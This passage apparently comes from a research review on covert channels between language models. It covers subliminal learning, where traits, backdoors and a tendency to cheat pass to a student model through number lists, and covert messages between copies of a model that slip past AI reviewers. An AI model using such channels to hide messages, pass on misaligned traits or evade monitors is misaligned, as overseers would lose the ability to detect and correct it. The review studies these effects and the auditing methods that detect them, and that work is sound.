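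Two instances of one model therefore share the same signature, and a secret could pass between them only through differences within that style. Sun and colleagues tested one kind of difference by changing how a Llama model picked each word from its list of likely ones. Classifiers could tell the resulting texts apart only 50 to 60 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. The researchers did not vary the information given to the model, and a secret in its context might leave a clearer trace.

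A model can pick up another model's signature through training. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on replies by Llama and another on replies by Gemma, and a classifier then told the two copies apart 98.9 percent of the time. The copies learned styles that anyone could measure in the training data, whereas in subliminal learning the data have no visible connection with the trait the model learns.

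Some models can now recognize these signatures without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. They gave other models one text at a time and asked which model had written it, without providing a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8 percent of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35 percent of the rest. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

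Several of the clues that the models cited do not affect a text's meaning. The models associated Claude with spaces around dashes, GPT with curly quotation marks and no comma before the final "and" in a list, and Gemini with a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. A human editor would probably correct such details without considering what they revealed about the text's source.

These signatures do not prove authorship. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed at least 89 percent of texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs.

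### Recognising its own writing

If an instance could tell that a copy had written a text, it might treat the text differently. An instance could easily encounter a copy's text because many parties can use the same model, as *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) points out. A new call has no memory of writing the text, so it can recognize the text only through what *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls "distributional regularities".

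Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed models two summaries of a news article, one their own and one by a person or another model. GPT-4 correctly identified its own 73.5 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse at first, but after fine-tuning on 500 examples they were right more than 90 percent of the time. When shown only one summary, GPT-4 was the only model that could distinguish its own work from others', and it rarely identified any summary as its own.

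Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could tell its own writing from people's, but the base version, which had no chat training, could not. The ability may therefore come from chat training.

Other tests found almost no such ability. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to choose the author of a text from a list of all ten. They were right between 10 and 11 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. At least 94 percent of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40 percent of the texts.

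Results may vary so much partly because models use length to guess which text is theirs. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had models pick their own solution from a pair of coding solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 83.9 percent of the time against DeepSeek-V3 but only 31.5 percent against GPT-5. It tended to claim the longer solution, and its own were usually longer than DeepSeek's and shorter than GPT-5's. Across 14 pairings of models, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was longer. When the models judged one solution at a time, they averaged between 49 and 58 percent accuracy on their own and others' code, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

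Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and type labels from the code and replaced the programmers' variable names with standard ones. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok 4 Fast fell from 81.9 to 45.2 percent, but a simple trained classifier identified GPT-5's code in 93.9 percent of these pairs. The code still contained a detectable signal, but GPT-5 didn't use it when asked. Most models in this study were small or fast versions, and the programs averaged only 7 to 20 lines, so newer models might do better on longer code.

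*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 21 models under several test formats. Accuracy depended on the kind of text and on whether models judged one text or two. Models also tended to claim whichever text they considered better as their own, which raises a model's accuracy against weaker models and lowers it against stronger ones. Even after the researchers adjusted for differences in the models' public quality ratings, 17 of 23 model configurations were clearly above chance at picking their own text from a pair. The researchers did not control for length, so some of this could have the same cause as the results on code.

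They also trained models to claim another model's writing as their own, and this worked too, so telling styles apart evidently doesn't require special access to oneself. In some settings, though, a model identifies its own texts more accurately than those of other models. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) reports that Claude, without training for the task, correctly labelled 79.1 percent of its own political analyses, compared with 62.2 percent of GPT's and 43.6 percent of Mistral's. This could also reflect a tendency to answer "Claude". Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, found that six leading models did better than chance at locating passages that another model had changed in their stories, although accuracy varied widely between pairs of models.

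Self-recognition gives a model at most one bit of information per text, which is whether the text is its own. An instance might infer from that bit that a copy is addressing it, but could not infer what the copy knew.

### What a writer can put into its style

There is much less evidence about senders. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes one relevant test. Researchers steered two variants of a model separately by altering their internal activations, then tried to tell the variants' texts apart with a classifier. Such a test can show whether a difference inside the sender leaves a detectable trace in its writing. But the researchers imposed that difference from outside, and the test didn't measure how the model itself responds to the text.

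Desai and colleagues tested something closer to an exchange between two calls of one model. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit users and the forum where each was active, and asked it to write two comments in each person's style. In separate calls, they then showed the same model a comment and asked it to name the person. For 88 of the users, it gave the right name from at least one of the two comments.

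Nearly all the successes came from accounts that the model could already recognize. It succeeded for 74 of the 166 accounts that it reported being familiar with and whose real comments it could identify, but for none of the 149 accounts where neither was true. Both calls could use the same information stored in the weights, so the researchers didn't have to supply a code.

In the first call, the model was told to imitate someone and could choose what to write about. The subject or opinions in a comment may have identified the person as much as the style did, and a human reader who knew the account might have recognised it too. A hidden message would have to work when the task fixes the content and the model can choose only the wording.

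## Can a model pass traits to its copies through meaningless-looking data?

A language model can pass a trait to a copy of itself through lists of arbitrary numbers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told one model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the same model on its output. The copy began to prefer owls too. The preference must have been carried by which numbers the first model picked. A version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

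### Owls, numbers and a second copy

The experiment is a case of distillation, the common practice of training a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. It had five steps:

1. The researchers gave a model a trait, which made it the teacher. Often they used a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, such as "You love owls." In other runs they trained the trait into the model.
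2. They asked the teacher for number sequences, and it produced lists like "285, 574, 384".
3. They threw out every reply that broke a strict format, which left nothing but numbers and separators.
4. They trained the original model further on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt. This was the student.
5. They asked the student questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

For comparison, the original model and a control student answered the same questions. The control student had trained on numbers that the original model generated without a system prompt. The owl teacher's student named owls substantially more often than either, so training on numbers alone can't explain the difference. Experiments with other animals and with trees gave similar results.

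A misaligned teacher, one inclined to give harmful or malicious answers, passed on that tendency in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations such as 666. Traits also passed through computer code and through written reasoning about maths problems. In the reasoning test, Cloud and colleagues kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless. Students of the misaligned teacher still gave misaligned answers to open questions, while students of other teachers did not. Language models asked to classify the data couldn't reliably detect the traits, and the researchers found no sign of them after reading many examples.

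The relabelled photographs of Ilyas and colleagues also taught a new network something that people could not see in the data. Those photographs contained patterns that really predict cats and ships, so networks of other designs could learn from them. The lists of numbers don't predict anything about owls, which makes them closer to Nakkiran's altered images, which exploited the quirks of one set of weights and taught almost nothing to networks that started from fresh weights. But a student in subliminal learning starts with the teacher's weights, so it shares their quirks.

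### Why a copy moves towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, a single, small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) works through the algebra for a squared error. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and f(x; θ) the list of outputs from a network with weights θ for an input x. Acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + d. The Jacobian J is a table of how fast each output changes as each weight changes, measured at θ₀ for the input x.

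1. If d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd.
2. The student trains to reduce ½‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀ + d)‖², half the squared difference between the two sets of outputs. At θ₀, the slope of this error is −JᵀJd.
3. A training step moves the weights a short way down the slope, so the student's weights change by Δ = ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number.
4. The inner product of two changes is positive if they point in broadly the same direction. Here it is

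d · Δ = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. It moves the student closer unless Jd is zero, meaning the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs for that input. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small step down the slope of some loss, d points down that slope. The student's step then lowers the same loss or leaves it unchanged, even though the student has received no example of the trait.

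A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Let a be how much the model likes owls, and let the number it writes be 0.1a + b. A teacher whose a has gone up by 1 writes a number that is 0.1 higher. When a copy of the original model trains to match this number, one step with learning rate η raises b by 0.1η and a by 0.01η. Most of the change is in b, but the copy also comes to like owls slightly more. In a different model, which writes −0.1a + b, the same correction lowers a, so that model comes to like owls less.

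The argument assumes that teacher and student start from identical weights, that the teacher hasn't moved far, and that the student takes one small step to match the teacher's actual outputs. But language-model students take hundreds or thousands of steps, and in most experiments they train on words drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities. The result also concerns only d as a whole, so if a teacher has changed in many ways over many training steps, its student could move closer to it without picking up the love of owls.

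### Learning digits from random noise

A small image classifier lets researchers check what happens over many steps. Cloud and colleagues showed that a student could learn to recognise handwritten digits without training on a digit or on the outputs that stand for digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this with a network that has thirteen outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, and its training ignored the three spare outputs. The student started with the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on 60,000 images of random noise.

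The students then classified real digits correctly 55.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Over 100 runs, accuracy ranged from 26 to 76 percent. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would most improve its digit recognition. The two directions were slightly aligned on 78 percent of steps. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

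To test whether this slight agreement mattered, the researchers removed it from each step without changing the rest of the training. The student matched the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits dropped to 10.1 percent. It had therefore learned the digits from a tiny effect repeated over many steps. Kitkana and Arora also tried an existing remedy called liminal training, which keeps the student close to its original behaviour early on and then gradually relaxes this constraint. It slowed the learning, but final accuracy was still 49.0 percent.

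Li and colleagues use the same algebra to explain why a student learns more from noise than from real pictures. Structured pictures may activate parts of the network that have little to do with digits, whereas noise activates every part a little. The number of spare outputs also limits the transfer, because for each input the teacher can influence the student only through those outputs.

### The same numbers can teach a lot or nothing

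In language models, the strength of the effect depends heavily on how developers train the student. They often leave its original weights fixed and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of numbers used to adjust those weights. The adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each table of weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when all of the model's weights were trained, and concludes that the effect is a by-product of adapters.

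Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the peak to the earlier experiment's learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. The experiment used the same rate for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, students with the lowest ranks picked up the trait most. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher told to love cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights could all change.

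Adapters aren't necessary, however. After training on 500,000 sequences, the student with no adapter acquired a strong preference for cats, as did students with adapters of every rank tested. Repetition did not make up for having fewer sequences. After 40 passes over the same 10,000 sequences, students with high-rank adapters still had a weaker preference for cats than those that had made two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the numbers one by one. With more examples or fewer adjustable weights, the simplest way to fit the data may be to become more like the teacher.

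A penalty that keeps the adapter's weights small strengthened the transfer, although it might be expected to limit side effects. A developer also can't conclude that a dataset is safe by training one student on it and finding no effect, since the same data might have a large effect under other settings.

Whether a trait shows up also depends on the student's prompt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes a Qwen model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of answers about its favourite animal. The figure was 13.0 percent with no system prompt and 0.9 percent with Qwen's usual prompt, compared with 8.9 percent before training. A test using only Qwen's usual prompt would have missed the trait. The wording of the question can also hide a trait. Feng and colleagues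 found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when given everyday requests, such as writing a short story.

### Skills, triggers and cheating at chess

A fondness for owls is a simple trait, and one sentence in a prompt can produce it. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried four traits that are harder to describe or more worrying:

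- **An arbitrary function.** The teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which no model could have met before. The score is the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions explain.
- **Letter counting.** The teacher learned to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words.
- **A backdoor.** The teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name, and in English otherwise.
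- **Cheating.** The researchers altered the teacher's internal activations so that it cheated in a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the software.

| Trait | Data from the teacher | For comparison | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary function | Lists of words, answers to everyday requests | 0.27 (best straight-line fit) | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Letter counting | Answers to everyday requests | 27.3% (original model) | 95.2% | 59.8% |
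| French after a woman's name | Numbers | 0.0% (men's names) | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Cheating at chess | Numbers | 10.9% (original model) | Nearly 100% | 58.3% |

Students cheated in at most 7.3 percent of games when the researchers had left their teachers unaltered or had altered them at random. The chess result is therefore good evidence that misbehaviour can pass through numbers into a multi-step task. The backdoor result shows that a student can pick up both a behaviour and the condition that triggers it, since the student's training data contained neither names nor French.

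Only the letter-counting student in the table learned from the teacher's text alone. The others received the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, restricted in some cases to permitted tokens. Companies distil models this way, but it gives the student far more information than a person would find in the finished lists. With text alone, transferring the backdoor took 50 times as many sequences and reached at most 17.0 percent. The arbitrary function did not transfer at all, although the student learned to reply with four whole numbers, which the original model did only 0.1 percent of the time.

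### When teacher and student are different models

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher influenced a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student built on Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. The *Nature* paper limits its claim to models with the same or "behaviourally matched" bases. Dubiński and colleagues found the same limit with letter counting. A Nemotron model scored 9.5 percent after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3 percent after training on answers from an ordinary Qwen model. Teaching it the skill directly raised its score to 80.9 percent, which shows that it was able to learn it.

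These failures suggested that shared starting weights were essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) tested this on Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models whose developers had released versions that differ in just one respect. They trained many students under a range of settings and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The table gives the share of students that met this test and, among them, the typical rise in the probability of naming the animal.

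| What differed between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of training data (Pythia) | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights (Pythia) | 16% | 1.9 |
| Starting weights and order of data (Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 |
| Nothing (OLMo) | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights and training text (OLMo) | 37% | 2.5 |
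| Size (Pythia) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more students passed the mark than chance would allow, so teacher and student need not share any of these properties. But transfer between unlike models was usually much weaker, and the medians overstate its strength because they leave out the students that fell short. The strongest cases in Pythia often came after training so long that it harmed the students' general language ability. Transfer between unlike models doesn't contradict the proof, which gives a condition under which transfer must happen but doesn't rule out transfer without it.

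Tang and colleagues also found that a model's ability to pass on a trait is separate from its ability to pick one up. Pythia's developers had released copies of each model from many points in its original training, and the researchers used these copies as both teachers and students. Numbers from a teacher built on the copy saved after 85,000 steps influenced later copies more than they influenced that copy itself. A simple formula accounted for 95 to 98 percent of the variation in transfer between Pythia copies. It multiplies a score for the teacher by a score for the student and corrects for how close together the two copies are. Two models that share most of their training can therefore pass a trait much more easily in one direction than in the other.

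Traits pass between different models more readily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe "phantom transfer", in which a teacher model that prefers, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday requests, and filters remove every answer that refers to the country. Students from other model families still pick up the preference when trained on the remaining answers. Follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference that people and language models could often identify by reading the text, so it is less hidden there than in a list of numbers.

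### What in the numbers carries the trait?

Some of a language model's tokens overlap in its internal representation, like the features in a superposed image classifier. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) summarises how Amir Zur and colleagues use this overlap to explain the passing of traits. Raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of an unrelated token such as "087", and telling a model to love "087" can make it favour owls. Such pairs are called entangled tokens. On this account, a teacher model that loves owls would write "087" more often than usual, and training a student model on that output would make it favour owls too.

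Good evidence suggests that entangled tokens are not the main cause. The trait still passed when Simon Schrodi and colleagues excluded these tokens from training. In twelve settings, Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared several predictors of which teacher traits would strengthen which student preferences. Two measures based on entangled tokens had correlations from −0.13 to 0.44. A measure based on the teacher's internal activations predicted better, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81.

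Schrodi and colleagues located the signal in divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. For example, after "285, 574", an owl teacher might be most likely to write 384 and a cat teacher 391. A student can learn about the trait from that position, but not from positions where the teachers agree. Masking the divergence tokens during training removed most of the effect. This result doesn't explain why training on those tokens makes a student talk about owls.

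Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the answer inside the models. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's activations, pushes its behaviour in some direction. They calculated one for each teacher:

teacher's vector = the average of (activations with the trait prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)

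Removing this vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer, even though the trait prompt was still there. Adding the vector to a model without the prompt produced numbers that passed on the trait. As the student trained, its activations shifted in much the same direction. Undoing this shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

This account explains why some traits don't pass to a student. In tests of 16 animals, adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never made a Qwen model name that animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. The account also suggests why traits don't pass between unlike models. Two such models represent owls with different directions, so a change that helps one predict the teacher's numbers may not help the other. Applying an OLMo model's own trait directions made it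 worse at predicting numbers from Qwen teachers with the same traits.

Blank and colleagues don't claim that a vector accounts for everything, and later tests indicate that it doesn't. The best single vector that Dubiński and colleagues found for their arbitrary function did as well as the student on ordinary test questions, scoring 0.39 to the student's 0.38. When they shifted every input by a half, so that it lay between the whole numbers used in training, the vector's score fell to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found the expected vector in students whose teachers had received one directly, but not in students of prompted teachers. However, they calculated their vectors from requests to describe an animal and used different models, so the two studies may not have looked for the same thing.

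Tang and colleagues tested whether the order of the numbers matters. They counted how often a biased teacher began its reply with each number, then replaced every number in the unbiased model's lists with a random draw weighted by those counts. As a result, no number depended on the prompt or on its neighbours. These artificial lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. Earlier studies found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect in several larger chat models. The frequencies alone can therefore carry much of a trait in some models, while in others the transfer depends more on the order of the numbers.

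These explanations mostly fit together. A prompt about owls shifts the teacher's activations, which changes the odds of certain numbers, but the change is visible only where it alters which number the teacher picks. A student can learn to reproduce those odds by making a similar shift in its own activations, which then affects what it says about animals. If simple number frequencies carry much of the signal, a monitor could detect that something is wrong by comparing them with the unbiased model's, but it couldn't tell from the counts alone that the trait was a love of owls.

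### An arbitrary code with blurred meanings

Much of the link between owls and particular numbers seems to come from accidents in the model's weights, which would explain why people find nothing in the lists. Hadley and Gultepe tested whether such links come from human text instead. For example, a teacher that loves cats might favour 9 because cats proverbially have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights before using it as both teacher and student, which should weaken any association learned from human text. The preference that students acquired instead became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model.

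Hadley and Gultepe inferred that similar traits, such as loving lions and loving tigers, need not produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong's results suggest otherwise. They trained students on data from teachers with 30 traits of one kind, such as colours, and measured how the probability of every possible answer changed. In 75.3 percent of cases, another answer gained more probability than the teacher's own trait. For example, a teacher that loved emerald raised its student's preference for green more than for emerald. Teachers with similar traits also tended to shift the probabilities of similar numbers. Both can be true if the choice of numbers for "green" is arbitrary but the model represents emerald close to green, and so produces nearly the same numbers for both. A student would then learn the approximate trait more reliably than the exact one.

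### From numbers to pictures

Amjith and colleagues used Qwen3-VL, a model that handles text and images. They trained each student on 100,000 number sequences, leaving the part that first processes images untouched, then showed them unrelated pictures, such as clouds and landscapes. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of these pictures had moved towards those of pictures showing the teacher's trait.

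The image generator Qwen-Image uses the same model to process its prompts, so the researchers could replace that model with a student. When the student's teacher had a preference for cats, the share of pictures showing a cat rose by 8.9 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature". When the teacher had a preference for owls, the share showing an owl rose by 7.9 points for "A creature of the night". Students of teachers with a preference for a colour or an art style hardly affected the pictures. The generator takes the colour of a dress, for example, mainly from the word "dress", and the student's shift was spread over all the words in the prompt, leaving too little at that word to change the colour.

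Most such experiments use teachers that love something, so they can't show whether students learn the preference or only its subject. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. For the most part, students learned the subject but not the attitude. When asked which animal they loved, the cat hater's students named a cat 39 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for a cat lover's students and 8 percent for the original model. The cat hater's students also made the generator draw more cats, though the effect was weaker than with the cat lover's students. The attitude did carry over for the colour crimson. Students named it as their favourite in 65 percent of answers if the teacher loved it and 3 percent if the teacher hated it.

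### Reading a trait out of data and weights

The trait is hard to find by reading the lists, but a copy of the teacher's model can help. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* starts from the fact that, if the trait came from a system prompt, no other prompt should explain the data better. On average, the model's error in predicting the data under a trial prompt s is

error(s) = a constant + the gap between the teacher's probabilities and the model's probabilities under s

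The gap is never negative, and it is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt. Trying every prompt is impossible, so SALVE replaces the prompt with adjustable numbers and tunes them until the model predicts the data well. It then asks the model to put those numbers into words, and builds a written prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions with the lowest error. The resulting prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number data. Seven methods that don't ask the model to describe its tuned prompt never named it.

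SALVE also found the trait in some datasets that had no effect on a student, so the information was in the numbers but the student hadn't learned it from them. When the researchers changed which parts of the student could adapt, some models that had seemed immune acquired the trait.

A developer who has the student's weights can look for the trait there instead. Amjith and colleagues' "weight lens" takes the difference between the weights before and after training and measures how strongly it points towards the model's representation of each of 12,688 English words. The trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. When another word ranked first, it was closely related to the trait, such as "kitten" for cat or "turquoise" for teal. The lens also worked for colours, which never appeared in the generated pictures.

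The weight lens compares words from a list. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, devised a method for an auditor who has no idea what to look for. They have one teacher produce several datasets on different tasks and train a separate copy of the original model on each. The tasks call for different skills, so the copies' weights change by different amounts in the directions that matter for those skills. The trait should leave a similar mark every time. Their formula looks for the direction that is most consistent:

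estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × (the average change in the weights)

S measures how much the changes vary from dataset to dataset. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait's direction and by 1, 5 and 9 along a skill's direction, and the two vary independently. The average change is larger for the skill, at 5 compared with 1, but dividing each average by the variance along that direction makes the trait's value larger, at 50 compared with about 0.5.

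The formula returns a direction even when there is no trait, so the auditor has to exaggerate the change along it and watch what the model does. In Egan and colleagues' tests, exaggerating an animal preference made models mention the animal in answers on other subjects, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. The method would miss a trait that some datasets pass on strongly and others hardly at all. Most tests of these methods used favourite animals or colours, which have short names. A conditional habit, such as answering women in French, would be harder to recognise from a list of words.

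### Why this is leakage

In these experiments, a model passed information about a trait to a copy of itself through data that people couldn't interpret. The data counts as a hidden message only if the teacher chose its numbers because of their effect on the student. That is worth checking because some of the system prompts told the teacher to "imbue your answers with your love for the animal", so a capable model might have been trying to encode owls in its numbers.

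But the effect doesn't depend on such an instruction. It also occurs when researchers train the trait into the teacher or add a vector to its activations. Blank and colleagues even used random vectors, which have no meaning a teacher could intend to convey, and the students still learned to behave internally as if the same vector had been added to them. The effect also appears in the digit classifier, which has no language and no concept of a student. And numbers from a teacher that hates cats can make its students name cats as animals they love, so the teacher probably isn't choosing the numbers to spread its hatred.

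The teachers also weren't rewarded for what their students learned, and their weights stayed fixed while the students trained. CycleGAN's first generator, by contrast, improved because the second could read its texture. Another difference is that the students acquired the trait by training on thousands of examples rather than by reading the numbers as input.

A person could still use the effect to send something on purpose. Feng and colleagues describe a technique called logit-linear selection, which selects examples from an existing dataset of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected, that developers use to teach models what people like. For each pair, a model calculates how much a prompt such as "You really love owls" would make it favour the preferred answer more. Keeping only the pairs with the largest increases produces a dataset that can pass on the trait. According to *Verbalizing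 Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, data selected this way can make models flattering or misaligned, even when the student differs from the model that scored the pairs. The sender is whoever selected the pairs, because the original writers of the answers had no such purpose.

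## Do today's models use such channels between calls?

A hidden message can pass between ordinary calls only if the sender can write it and has a reason to, the receiver can read it without any training on it, and the two share a code. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers searched for texts that worked or told a model what to convey, so it can show what models are able to do but not what they do unasked.

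### Reading cues that a reviewer misses

In *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, Shah, Chooi and colleagues (2026) tested whether innocent-looking text could sway a copy of the model that wrote it. They had Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, write 100 neutral system prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 separately wrote 100 dilemmas, such as whether a financial start-up should commit to Amazon's or Google's cloud service for five years. A third model checked each pairing of prompt and dilemma three times, and the researchers dropped any it flagged as biased. For each remaining pairing, another copy of Gemma settled the dilemma under that system prompt.

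The researchers looked at options that Gemma chose less than half the time under a standard prompt, and 3 percent of the time on average. Adding a random prompt from the set raised this average to 15 percent, and the most effective prompt for each option raised it to 58 percent. In the cloud example, one prompt described a warm, patient counsellor who favours growth and novelty over playing it safe. With that prompt, Gemma recommended Google in all 25 trials, compared with none before.

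A receiver can therefore pick up cues that an AI reviewer misses. But Gemma wrote the prompts without knowing the dilemmas, so it can't have been trying to influence the choices. The researchers found the best prompts by trying them all. A sender could match the 58 percent only if it could predict how its copy would respond, and Shah and colleagues doubt that current models can do this unaided.

### Writing a message on request

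Another group of researchers asked OpenAI's o3-mini to hide a short message in harmless-looking text. They gave it a list of numbers to use as a secret key, let it choose its own method, and had a second model check the text for anything suspicious. o3-mini had no code tools, so it had to work through all the encoding in text.

The encoder always tried to hide the message but often made simple mistakes. It also often didn't use the key, so a reader without the key could decode the text just as easily. The decoder sometimes failed to work out the method but rarely made mistakes after working it out. Encoding was evidently harder than decoding, as one might expect, because a decoder can check whether its output makes sense and try again if it doesn't.

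This is weak evidence about current models because OpenAI released o3-mini in early 2025, and the researchers expected code tools to remove many of the errors.

### Do copies have a code of their own?

The same researchers tested whether a model decodes messages from its own copies better than other models do. When the sender and receiver had the same secret key, DeepSeek and Gemini models decoded o3-mini's messages as successfully as o3-mini did. Sharing weights gave no advantage, probably because the sender used well-known methods that any capable model could guess.

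Copies did somewhat better when the sender had to invent the key itself. GPT-4.1 could then decode about half of the messages it had encoded, while other models were less successful. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to favour one particular key, no other model could decode its messages. Shared weights can therefore replace an agreed key, at least partly, when the choice is arbitrary and different models tend to choose differently. But these ciphers were deliberate, so the results don't show whether copies also share accidental associations, like the entangled tokens proposed as an explanation for subliminal learning, that could work as a code during an ordinary call.

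An additional experiment by Shah and colleagues comes closer to this. They told a model to love a certain word, then had it write a system prompt for a helpful assistant without mentioning anything related to the word. A copy of the model and eight other models each received this prompt and chose one word from a list of four. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each of 40 words, using nine Claude, GPT and Gemini models in turn as the sender. They measured the steganographic gap, with the copy as receiver and each of the other models as sentinel, and divided it by the receiver's gain:

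normalised gap = 1 − (sentinel's gain ÷ receiver's gain)

A normalised gap of 1 means that the prompt influenced only the copy. When the word was "duty", a prompt by Gemini 3 Flash raised its copy's choice of that word by 95 percentage points, with a gap of 0.993, so the sentinels' gain was less than one point. A person can see a possible link to duty in this prompt, which asks for integrity, discipline and strict adherence to instructions. When the word was "village", a prompt by Claude Opus 4.6 raised its copy's choice of that word by 100 points, although the prompt reads like a standard list of rules about helpfulness, honesty and safety.

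These examples are striking but don't establish how common the effect is. For 90 percent of the words, at least one receiver consistently outperformed most of the sentinels. That result is fairly easy to get with nine models. If each had an independent one-in-four chance of doing so by luck, at least one would succeed for more than 90 percent of the words. The gap can also mislead when a sentinel already favours the word. Claude Sonnet chose "village" every time even without the prompt, so its score could not rise.

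The experiment also doesn't show whether the models were trying to signal. A model told to love "duty" may use dutiful language without intending to communicate anything by it, much as a teacher model that loves owls writes slightly different numbers. A copy of the model could still respond to this unintentional leakage more strongly than other models would.

Copies of a model may also encode images in the same way. In *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?*, Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang built a signal and found that it could pass between systems that share an image encoder. Monitors' ability to detect it ranged from near chance to near perfect.

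### Prose, numbers and the route they take

Shah and colleagues also compared two kinds of carrier. They told a Qwen model to love one of 19 animals, then had it either answer everyday requests or write lists of numbers. Filters removed any mention of the animal from the answers. To see what made some examples more influential than others, the researchers scored each one in two ways:

- **Likelihood score:** the average of log P(token | trait prompt) − log P(token | no trait prompt), taken over all the tokens. It is high if the instruction to love the animal made the text more likely.
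- **Persona score:** how far the text moves the model's internal activations in the direction associated with the trait. The researchers used this as a stand-in for meaning that a careful reader could in principle recognise.

Researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen on the 10,000 examples with the highest scores and another on the 10,000 with the lowest. When the examples were prose, higher persona scores led to a stronger preference for the animal. When they were numbers, the persona score did not predict the strength of the preference, although the copies still picked it up. The likelihood score did predict which numbers would have the most effect, and selecting by it passed on a preference for elephants and dogs, which earlier attempts had failed to do.

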